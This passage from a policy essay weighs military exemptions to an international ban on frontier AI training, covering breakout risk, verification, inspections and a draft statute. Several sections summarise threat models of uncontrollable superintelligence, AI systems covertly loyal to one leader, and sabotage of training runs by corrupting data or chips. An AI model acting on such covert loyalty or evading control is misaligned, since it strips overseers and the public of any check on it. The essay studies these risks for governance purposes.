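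Taken literally, the claim that it does not matter who trains a dangerous model also counts against an international monopoly. If nobody can control superintelligence, an international laboratory cannot either, and the consistent position is to ban everyone from developing it. Defenders of a monopoly therefore have to argue that the owner matters to some extent. They can reasonably say that a developer with no competitors, watched by several governments, is more likely to stop in time than a secret laboratory in a race. But this argument depends on competition and scrutiny, so it is weaker than the claim that an army's model would be just as dangerous as anyone else's.

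### From banned company to defence contractor

Under a development ban, AI companies would still have their engineers and chips but could use them only for permitted work, such as running existing models. If the ban had a military exemption, a defence contract would be the only lawful way for them to continue frontier training. A company could move its training team into a subsidiary with security clearances, lease its chips to the defence ministry and train a model with the stated purpose of intelligence analysis. It would keep much of what its engineers learned and could return to the market well ahead of its competitors if the ban ended.

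*The Closing Window* expects AI companies to lobby against restraints on development, as they already lobby against regulation. Once a ban looked inevitable, they would presumably lobby for a wide exemption, and the defence ministry would have its own reasons to agree. The paper also warns that governments that foresee a ban may stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored capability. Negotiations over an exemption would give governments a reason to stockpile and time to do it.

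A military exemption would directly hurt the international developer, which would need the same few thousand experts as the exempt projects. A ministry could offer them work in their own country, perhaps at the company where they already work. The main limit on this diversion is money, because the government would have to pay for AI training that private investors pay for now. An exempt industry would therefore probably be smaller than the present one, though one well-funded team might be enough to reach the frontier.

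### Cover for violations

An exemption would also make it harder to catch anyone who exceeded it. Under a ban without exceptions, 5,000 unmonitored chips on a military base would be a breach regardless of their use. With an exemption, other governments would have to learn what the chips were training, how large the run was and whether the exemption covered it to show a breach, and the state could lawfully keep all of this secret.

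Suppose the exemption allowed military training runs up to 10^25 FLOP. From outside, a base that stopped at that limit would look just like one that let its chips run for another month. The permitted runs would provide an innocent explanation for unusual power use, a large chip order or the recruitment of AI researchers. The state itself might not know about a violation, because a contractor could use a classified site for an illegal run of its own, and secrecy laws would discourage its engineers from reporting it.

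The exemption would make a breach less simple to prove than under the Baruch Plan, where inspectors would only have had to find a national enrichment plant.

### Breakout and withdrawal

Most arms treaties let a state leave after giving notice, and an AI agreement probably would too. The notice period is meant to give the other states time to react. An exempt programme would make that time much less useful, because it would shorten the time needed for breakout, a rapid move from a permitted or hidden programme to the forbidden capability.

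Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that caps training compute. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, since about 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier survey require longer notice.

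A member with 10,000 exempt chips could start training without building anything. In four months its chips could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for four training runs of 10^25 FLOP each, and the exemption would make those runs lawful during the notice period. If the other members had no programmes of their own, they might only just have finished a data centre by then. A longer notice period would not help much, because the exempt army could keep training throughout it.

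Scher and colleagues worry about breakout even under a ban that exempts nobody. Their agreement preserves existing chips so that people can keep using AI, which means a state could move quickly if it decided to ignore the agreement. If states destroyed the chips and shut down the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time because they expect monitoring and enforcement to make up for it, but an exempt stock of chips would escape the monitoring.

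The exemption would also make it easier to leave the monopoly. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. A state that trained under an exemption and then withdrew with proper notice would not have violated anything. It would also have kept its engineers in practice and its equipment working, whereas an ordinary member would have to assemble a team again. The exempt state's leaders could therefore credibly threaten to leave, which would give them extra influence over the monopoly.

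One could reply that a state that can easily leave a treaty has less need to do so. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and to prefer agreements with a plausible exit. An exempt programme might give a nervous government a fallback and keep it in the treaty for longer. But it would leave the other members worse off, and they might want exempt programmes of their own.

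### A government without domestic rivals

An exemption could also endanger the citizens of the state that has it. Coups have usually required many helpers, and soldiers or officials can stop them by refusing to take part. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI systems could replace many of these people, allowing a small group to seize power without much support. They warn that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, designing weapons and planning. They also warn of AI systems loyal to one leader, perhaps in ways nobody else can detect.

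A ban with a military exemption would legally give the military exclusive access to new frontier models. Companies, universities, courts and opposition parties would have to use models from before the ban, while the army's models kept improving. Today, several companies have frontier models and can refuse some government requests, as Anthropic did. An engineer in an exempt programme could still refuse, but the ministry would own the model.

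Davidson and his co-authors want governments to avoid this by giving several institutions access to powerful AI, so they can check each other. A classified programme would fit badly with that advice, since only a few ministers, officers and legislators might know it exists. Scher and colleagues worry that, if AI companies continue as they are, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence that does what its makers want. An exempt programme could give control to a similarly small group.

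The international monopoly would also concentrate power, and on a larger scale. But its members would be separate governments with different interests, and each would have a reason to object if another tried to take control. Within a single country, there might be nobody outside the exempt programme with the technical means to notice such an attempt.

### What could an exemption buy?

Supporters of an exemption can argue that a powerful state may not join without one. Finke thinks a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. If the United States refused to join unless the Pentagon was exempt, the realistic alternative might be to leave both American companies and the Pentagon free to train frontier models. One exempt programme would then be better than several competing ones.

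That comparison holds only if other states don't change their demands when they hear about the exemption. China would almost certainly ask for one as well, and the two states would then have more reason to fear each other. The demand might also be negotiable, as the American plan to keep 2% of its chemical weapons proved to be. Negotiators who granted an exemption too early might never learn whether the state would have joined without it.

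Even if armies were exempt, a ban on private training would still remove most of the places where a dangerous model could appear, because companies train nearly all frontier models. It would also remove the easiest way for such a model to spread, which is for a company to publish its weights, as companies already do with some models. *The Closing Window* classes the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. An army would have little reason to publish its weights, although a spy might steal them.

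*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes nearly the reverse. It would have states verify and perhaps limit only the compute used for military AI, because controls on general-purpose models could harm innovation, privacy and competition. It also suggests, as a hypothesis, that compute may be a better guide to risk in military applications than in AI generally. A limit on armies alone would leave the opposite gap to a ban on companies alone, because an army could stay within its limit and buy a more capable general-purpose model from a company.

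An isolated military programme might also fall behind. It would have no paying customers and little published research to draw on, and it might not be able to recruit freely. Hendrycks and colleagues say that many of the top researchers in an American government project would have to be Chinese nationals, who would be hard to employ on classified work under the usual security rules. Secrecy would also slow the staff it did have, because they could not easily compare results.

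But if everyone else has stopped, even a slow programme would be behind only the international developer, and it could take the lead if that developer deliberately moved slowly out of caution. The shortage of staff would matter less as AI systems took over more of the research. If a military laboratory had one model that could do useful research, it could run many copies of it, and the citizenship requirements for human staff would not apply to them.

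### Could rivals deter an exempt programme?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different safeguard, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain dominance through superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would start such a project.

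The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what the project was doing. Hackers or bribed employees could then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, the rivals could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a large data centre would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long, the cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it.

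If this is right, an exemption might do little harm, because no army could use it for anything that frightened its rivals. The threat of sabotage could also make the exemption narrower in practice. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat to demand inspections, and that a government might accept them to show that its data centre was harmless. The paper also argues that treaties are unlikely to last without some threat of force. *The Closing Window* similarly argues that a halt to AI development would need credible enforcement, in extreme cases by military means.

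However, Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind a huge national project that satellites can see. Their criticism of AI monopolies is mostly about an American "Manhattan Project", and they mention an international consortium only briefly. An exempt programme could be far smaller. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 29 days on 10,000 chips, so rivals would have only about a month to discover it, decide that it was dangerous and break into a classified network. They could try to attack the site earlier, but they might then destroy computers used for routine military work, such as planning supply convoys.

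An attack on a military base would also be more provocative than an attack on a company. A government might dismiss some chip failures as bad luck, but it could hardly ignore a missile strike. For the deterrent to work, each side must know which projects the other would not tolerate, and an exemption makes this less clear because it treats some military training as acceptable in advance. Without agreed limits, a rival could sabotage a lawful training run, and the government conducting the run could call the sabotage an act of war.

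Deterrence also works less well against accidents. A leader who thinks a model is safe and far from superintelligence may not expect anyone to attack it. Rivals may share the leader's view of the model, and they could all be wrong.

### Who is right, and when?

An exemption would probably defeat the monopoly if it let the United States or China train on tens of thousands of chips without inspection. Either country could reach the frontier, each would suspect the other, and the international developer would lose the time it needed to be careful. If researchers are right that systems near today's frontier could quickly lead to systems that nobody can control, even one exempt programme would be too dangerous, whether or not a rival responded.

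With 1,000 exempt chips, a medium-sized country's army would need eight years to reach a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, and its rivals would probably have noticed by then. It would need only 29 days to reach a ceiling of 10^24, but the resulting model would be weaker than many that people can already download. Breaching the lower ceiling would therefore harm trust more than safety, at least until algorithms improved.

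Supporters of an exemption have the better case when the state would otherwise stay out of the monopoly, its companies would actually stop training, and outsiders could check that the exempt stock was too small to be dangerous. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

This uncertainty favours a small exemption over a large one. Allowing an army too few chips would delay some research, but negotiators could raise the limit later. If they allowed too many and the army trained a dangerous model, they could take the chips back, but there is no known way to verify that a state has deleted every copy of a model.

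## How could military AI training be banned or limited in practice?

A state that wanted to restrict its own military AI training could ban it outright, ban it but give the armed forces access to an international developer's models, confine it to one inspected site, or allow it only under temporary waivers. All four options would require someone to inspect classified data centres, and much of the technology for doing that without exposing secrets is still unbuilt or untested. Under an unrestricted exemption, the defence ministry would give up nothing and inspectors would have nothing to check, because no amount of military training would break the rules.

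### Banning every agency and contractor

An express statutory ban would forbid training above the ceiling and state that it applies to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and anyone they hire. Two definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave less room for argument. The first presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a ministry could not defend a run by saying it was only for intelligence analysis. The second counts operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as a raw total, whichever is higher, which avoids the gap in Miotti's 32-bit definition.

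A ban could still miss training that a ministry pays for abroad. Under the same draft, it is arguable whether a ministry "conducts" a run when it hires a foreign company to train a model in a country outside the treaty. The draft's article on forbidden research also bars states from funding, procuring, hosting or supervising such research. A national statute could apply the same prohibitions to training.

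Under a ban with no military exception, the armed forces would keep the models they already had but give up training better ones, even if a rival outside the treaty did so. The ban would fail if the government secretly broke it and then declined to prosecute itself. It would still be the easiest design to check, because inspectors who found a training run above the ceiling would not need to ask whether an exception covered it.

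### Access instead of training

A defence ministry might accept a ban more readily if an international developer supplied it with new models, because the army would have less reason to fear being stuck with old ones. Scher and colleagues' draft includes no such developer, and it gives a state access to models it did not train only if their owner agrees.

If the model ran on the developer's computers, the developer could withdraw it at any time and might be able to read the ministry's questions. If it ran on the ministry's computers, the questions would stay secret, but the developer would lose control of the copy. The two could instead guard the computers jointly, so that neither could alter or remove the model alone. In all three cases, the state would depend on a supplier it did not control, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic.

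A ministry with its own copy could also train it further. Scher and colleagues cap such training at 10^23 FLOP, which the 5,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach in about 14 hours at 40% efficiency. They also think verifying that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. Such use did not worry them much because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to help with that research, but a developer's newest models might be.

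### One declared defence site

A state could allow some military training at a single declared site, with permanent inspection and a limit on chips, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention confines protective work to small declared facilities. An annual cap on the site's total computing operations would also help, since inspectors would not have to decide where one training run ended and the next began.

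Both limits would have to shrink as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues' source estimates, a site with 900 chips would have to cut to 300 after one year and 100 after two to keep its models from becoming more capable. A ministry that had agreed to 900 chips might well refuse to cut to 100.

The site would also be vulnerable to attack. Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips in a few places partly because this makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. A defence ministry would worry that it also makes them easier for its enemies to find and attack. The design would fail if the state ran an undeclared second site, or if a dangerous model left the declared one.

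### Waivers that expire

American environmental law offers a model for temporary waivers. The president can exempt federal facilities from the Clean Air Act and from the main law on hazardous waste for up to a year at a time. Every January the president must report the past year's exemptions to Congress and give the reasons for them. A lack of money can justify an exemption only if the president asked Congress for the money and did not get it.

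The best-known exemption concerns the secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51. Former workers sued in 1994 over the burning of hazardous waste there. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the site, and a judge ruled that it had to publish the results unless the president granted an exemption. President Clinton granted one in September 1995, and he and his successors kept renewing it. The exemption covered only the disclosure of classified information, so the rules on waste still applied. An AI statute could similarly exempt a military site from disclosure while still subjecting it to inspections and the ceiling on training. However, the workers lost their case because the evidence was secret.

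Another power in the Clean Air Act shows how broadly a president can interpret "national security". The president may exempt industrial plants from limits on toxic pollutants for up to two years at a time if the technology to comply is not available and national security requires the exemption. In April 2025 President Trump used this power to exempt dozens of coal-fired power plants.

A year would be too long for an AI waiver. In that time 5,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for six training runs of 10^25, and Congress might not learn of them until the following January. A model trained under a waiver would also still exist after the waiver ended, whereas a power plant has to meet the limits again. An AI waiver would therefore have to describe and cover a single training run, state its maximum size, require that legislators be notified before training started, and specify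 what happened to the model afterwards.

Waiver renewal is the other weak point. Finke finds that a fixed time limit on a whole agreement is easy to verify and has good precedents, but that interested parties can lobby as the deadline approaches. A ministry and its contractors would have the same opportunity when a waiver came up for renewal.

A national waiver would also leave the state in breach of the treaty unless an international body agreed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an earlier version of Scher and colleagues' agreement. It would let a 15-member council approve exceptions by a two-thirds majority, with no member holding a veto. The Pentagon would need ten votes under this draft, but it would need China's consent under the later version.

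The table shows how each design would treat the defence ministry's run of 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example.

| Design | The ministry's run | Main cost to the state | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted exemption | Lawful | Rivals may demand the same | The race continues between armies |
| Express ban | Illegal for ministry and contractor | No new frontier models of its own | A secret breach that nobody prosecutes |
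| Ban with access | Illegal, but the ministry gets the developer's models | Dependence on an outside supplier | Further training or dangerous use of a copy |
| One declared site | Lawful only at the site and within its cap | Others know the site's location and capacity | A second, undeclared site |
| Temporary waiver | Lawful if a waiver names it | Disclosure to legislators and perhaps rivals | Routine renewal |

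### Checking a declared site

The declaration rules in Scher and colleagues' draft do not exempt military chips. Each state would have 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s, with its location and the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update this register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. Inspectors could check a military declaration against the chipmakers' sales records, since even a classified programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel.

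Inspectors would need to know what chips were doing, because a register of chips alone would not reveal a forbidden training run. Managed access could begin with joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible in under two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors outside former missile plants could similarly weigh departing vehicles, and x-ray some of them, without entering the plant. Cameras inside a data centre could point only at the chips, to show that nobody had added, removed or altered any.

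Measuring what chips are doing without reading the data is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes one way to do it. The operator would declare what the chips had computed. Secure computers that both sides trusted would repeat part of the work to check that the declaration was accurate. Power meters and other sensors would estimate the total computing done to check that nothing was left out. In principle, foreign inspectors would learn whether the declaration matched the checks, but nothing about the intelligence reports the ministry was processing.

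A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. Chips must exchange much more data to train a large model together than to run a finished one, so with slow enough connections, a ministry could use its models but could not efficiently train a large one. Scher is unsure whether this would still work if developers got better at training models across scattered chips. The draft he wrote with colleagues requires the operator to switch the chips off if no method gives enough assurance, and lets inspectors confirm that they stay off.

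### Finding an undeclared one

Satellites are the best public source of evidence about large hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that they can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. This estimate rests on one analysis, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried could hide even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

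Unusual readings in electricity records could justify an inspection but would not prove a breach, because many sites draw large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and factories and cryptocurrency mines can use as much power.

Insiders may be a better source of information about smaller sites. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size they consider. Their draft agreement protects public officials and contractors who report hidden chips or forbidden training, voids any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and has states offer them asylum. It also treats criminal charges against them as forbidden retaliation, so a state that joined would probably have to change its secrecy laws. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well such programmes would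 work, because that depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal they are.

States would also use their own spies and satellites, and the draft forbids them from interfering with each other's. If the evidence pointed to a site, its government would have to open it within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. But every member of the agreement's council must consent to that decision, and the only initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own bases. The earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It* requires only a majority of the council. The majority rule is better for a treaty meant largely to reassure those two countries about each other, though perhaps neither country would accept it.

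### What is ready?

Methods that rely on people are closest to ready. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, and intelligence agencies already exist. They expect that states could get around methods that rely on chips or sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could report on their own use securely enough to deter a state from cheating secretly. They knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared.

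*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to verify compliance with limits on research, including some aimed at covert projects. It ranks them by an informal assessment of their benefits and drawbacks, so the list is more a research agenda than a set of tested tools.

This work also leaves out some of the hardest parts of the military problem. Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess legal obstacles, conflicts over sovereignty, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips over several months. The ministry's run in the example would take about 58 days at 40% efficiency, near the short end of that range, and a ministry with more chips could finish sooner.

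### Would inspectors learn military secrets?

A defence ministry would object that inspections reveal where its computers are, how powerful they are and what it uses them for. Its training data might also identify its spies. Scher and colleagues' draft justifies this worry, because it would give inspectors the code and data for monitored runs and require the agreement's technical body to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both the US and Chinese governments. Under the earlier version, the agency would keep information about a declared run to itself unless it found a violation, but rival governments would then have to trust the agency instead of their own analysts.

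Supporters of inspection can reply that governments have accepted similar intrusions for nuclear weapons. Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide. A ministry that opened its sites would also learn about its rival's sites, and that information might be worth more to it than the secrets it lost.

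These replies work well for counting chips and measuring power, which reveal little about what a ministry knows. They work less well for reading training data, since a missile's flight data does not name anyone. A ministry could avoid such inspection by keeping its training runs below 10^22 FLOP, and the draft's lighter procedures for sensitive sites would help with the rest. But Scher and colleagues concede that having different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement if other states thought the rules unfair.

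### What a national statute would need to settle

A statute that applied an express ban, with a narrow power to grant waivers, could cover the main points in wording roughly like this:

- Who is bound: This Act applies to every person and every public body, including the armed forces and intelligence agencies, at home and abroad. Nobody may conduct, fund, procure or host a training run above the ceiling.
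- Contractors: A contractor is responsible for its own part in a forbidden run. Instructions or legal advice from a government customer are no defence.
- Waivers: A minister may permit a run above the ceiling only if the treaty body has approved it. Each waiver covers one run, states its maximum size and ends on a fixed date. The minister must send it to the legislature's intelligence committee before training starts.
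- Inspection: Inspectors with security clearances may enter any site that holds more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Officials may ask for measures that protect unrelated secrets, but they may not refuse entry.
- Remedies: The regulator may stop a forbidden run, seal the chips and take custody of every copy of the model it finds. No public money may pay for such a run.
- Personal liability: Anyone who knowingly orders, approves or conducts a forbidden run commits a crime, whatever their rank. A prosecutor independent of the government decides whether to charge them. It is not a crime to report a run to the regulator, the intelligence committee or the treaty body.

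The clause on inspection deliberately leaves out the power to refuse inspectors that American presidents have under the chemical weapons law.

In the example, the ministry would have to declare its 5,000 chips and get international approval before starting its 10^25 FLOP training run. Turning inspectors away from the base would itself break the law, and a prosecutor could prove that far more easily than the size of a classified training run.

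If the ministry hid the site instead, the regulator would probably depend on one of the contractor's engineers to report it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state has up to five days to answer another state's complaint and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council orders an inspection. If an engineer reported the site in the first month and the council acted quickly, inspectors could arrive before the training run finished. If they arrived later, the ministry might already have copied the model elsewhere.

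The statute might have the most influence before any training began. The contractor's executives would know when they signed the contract that the ministry's legal opinion could not protect them and that any of their engineers could lawfully report the project.
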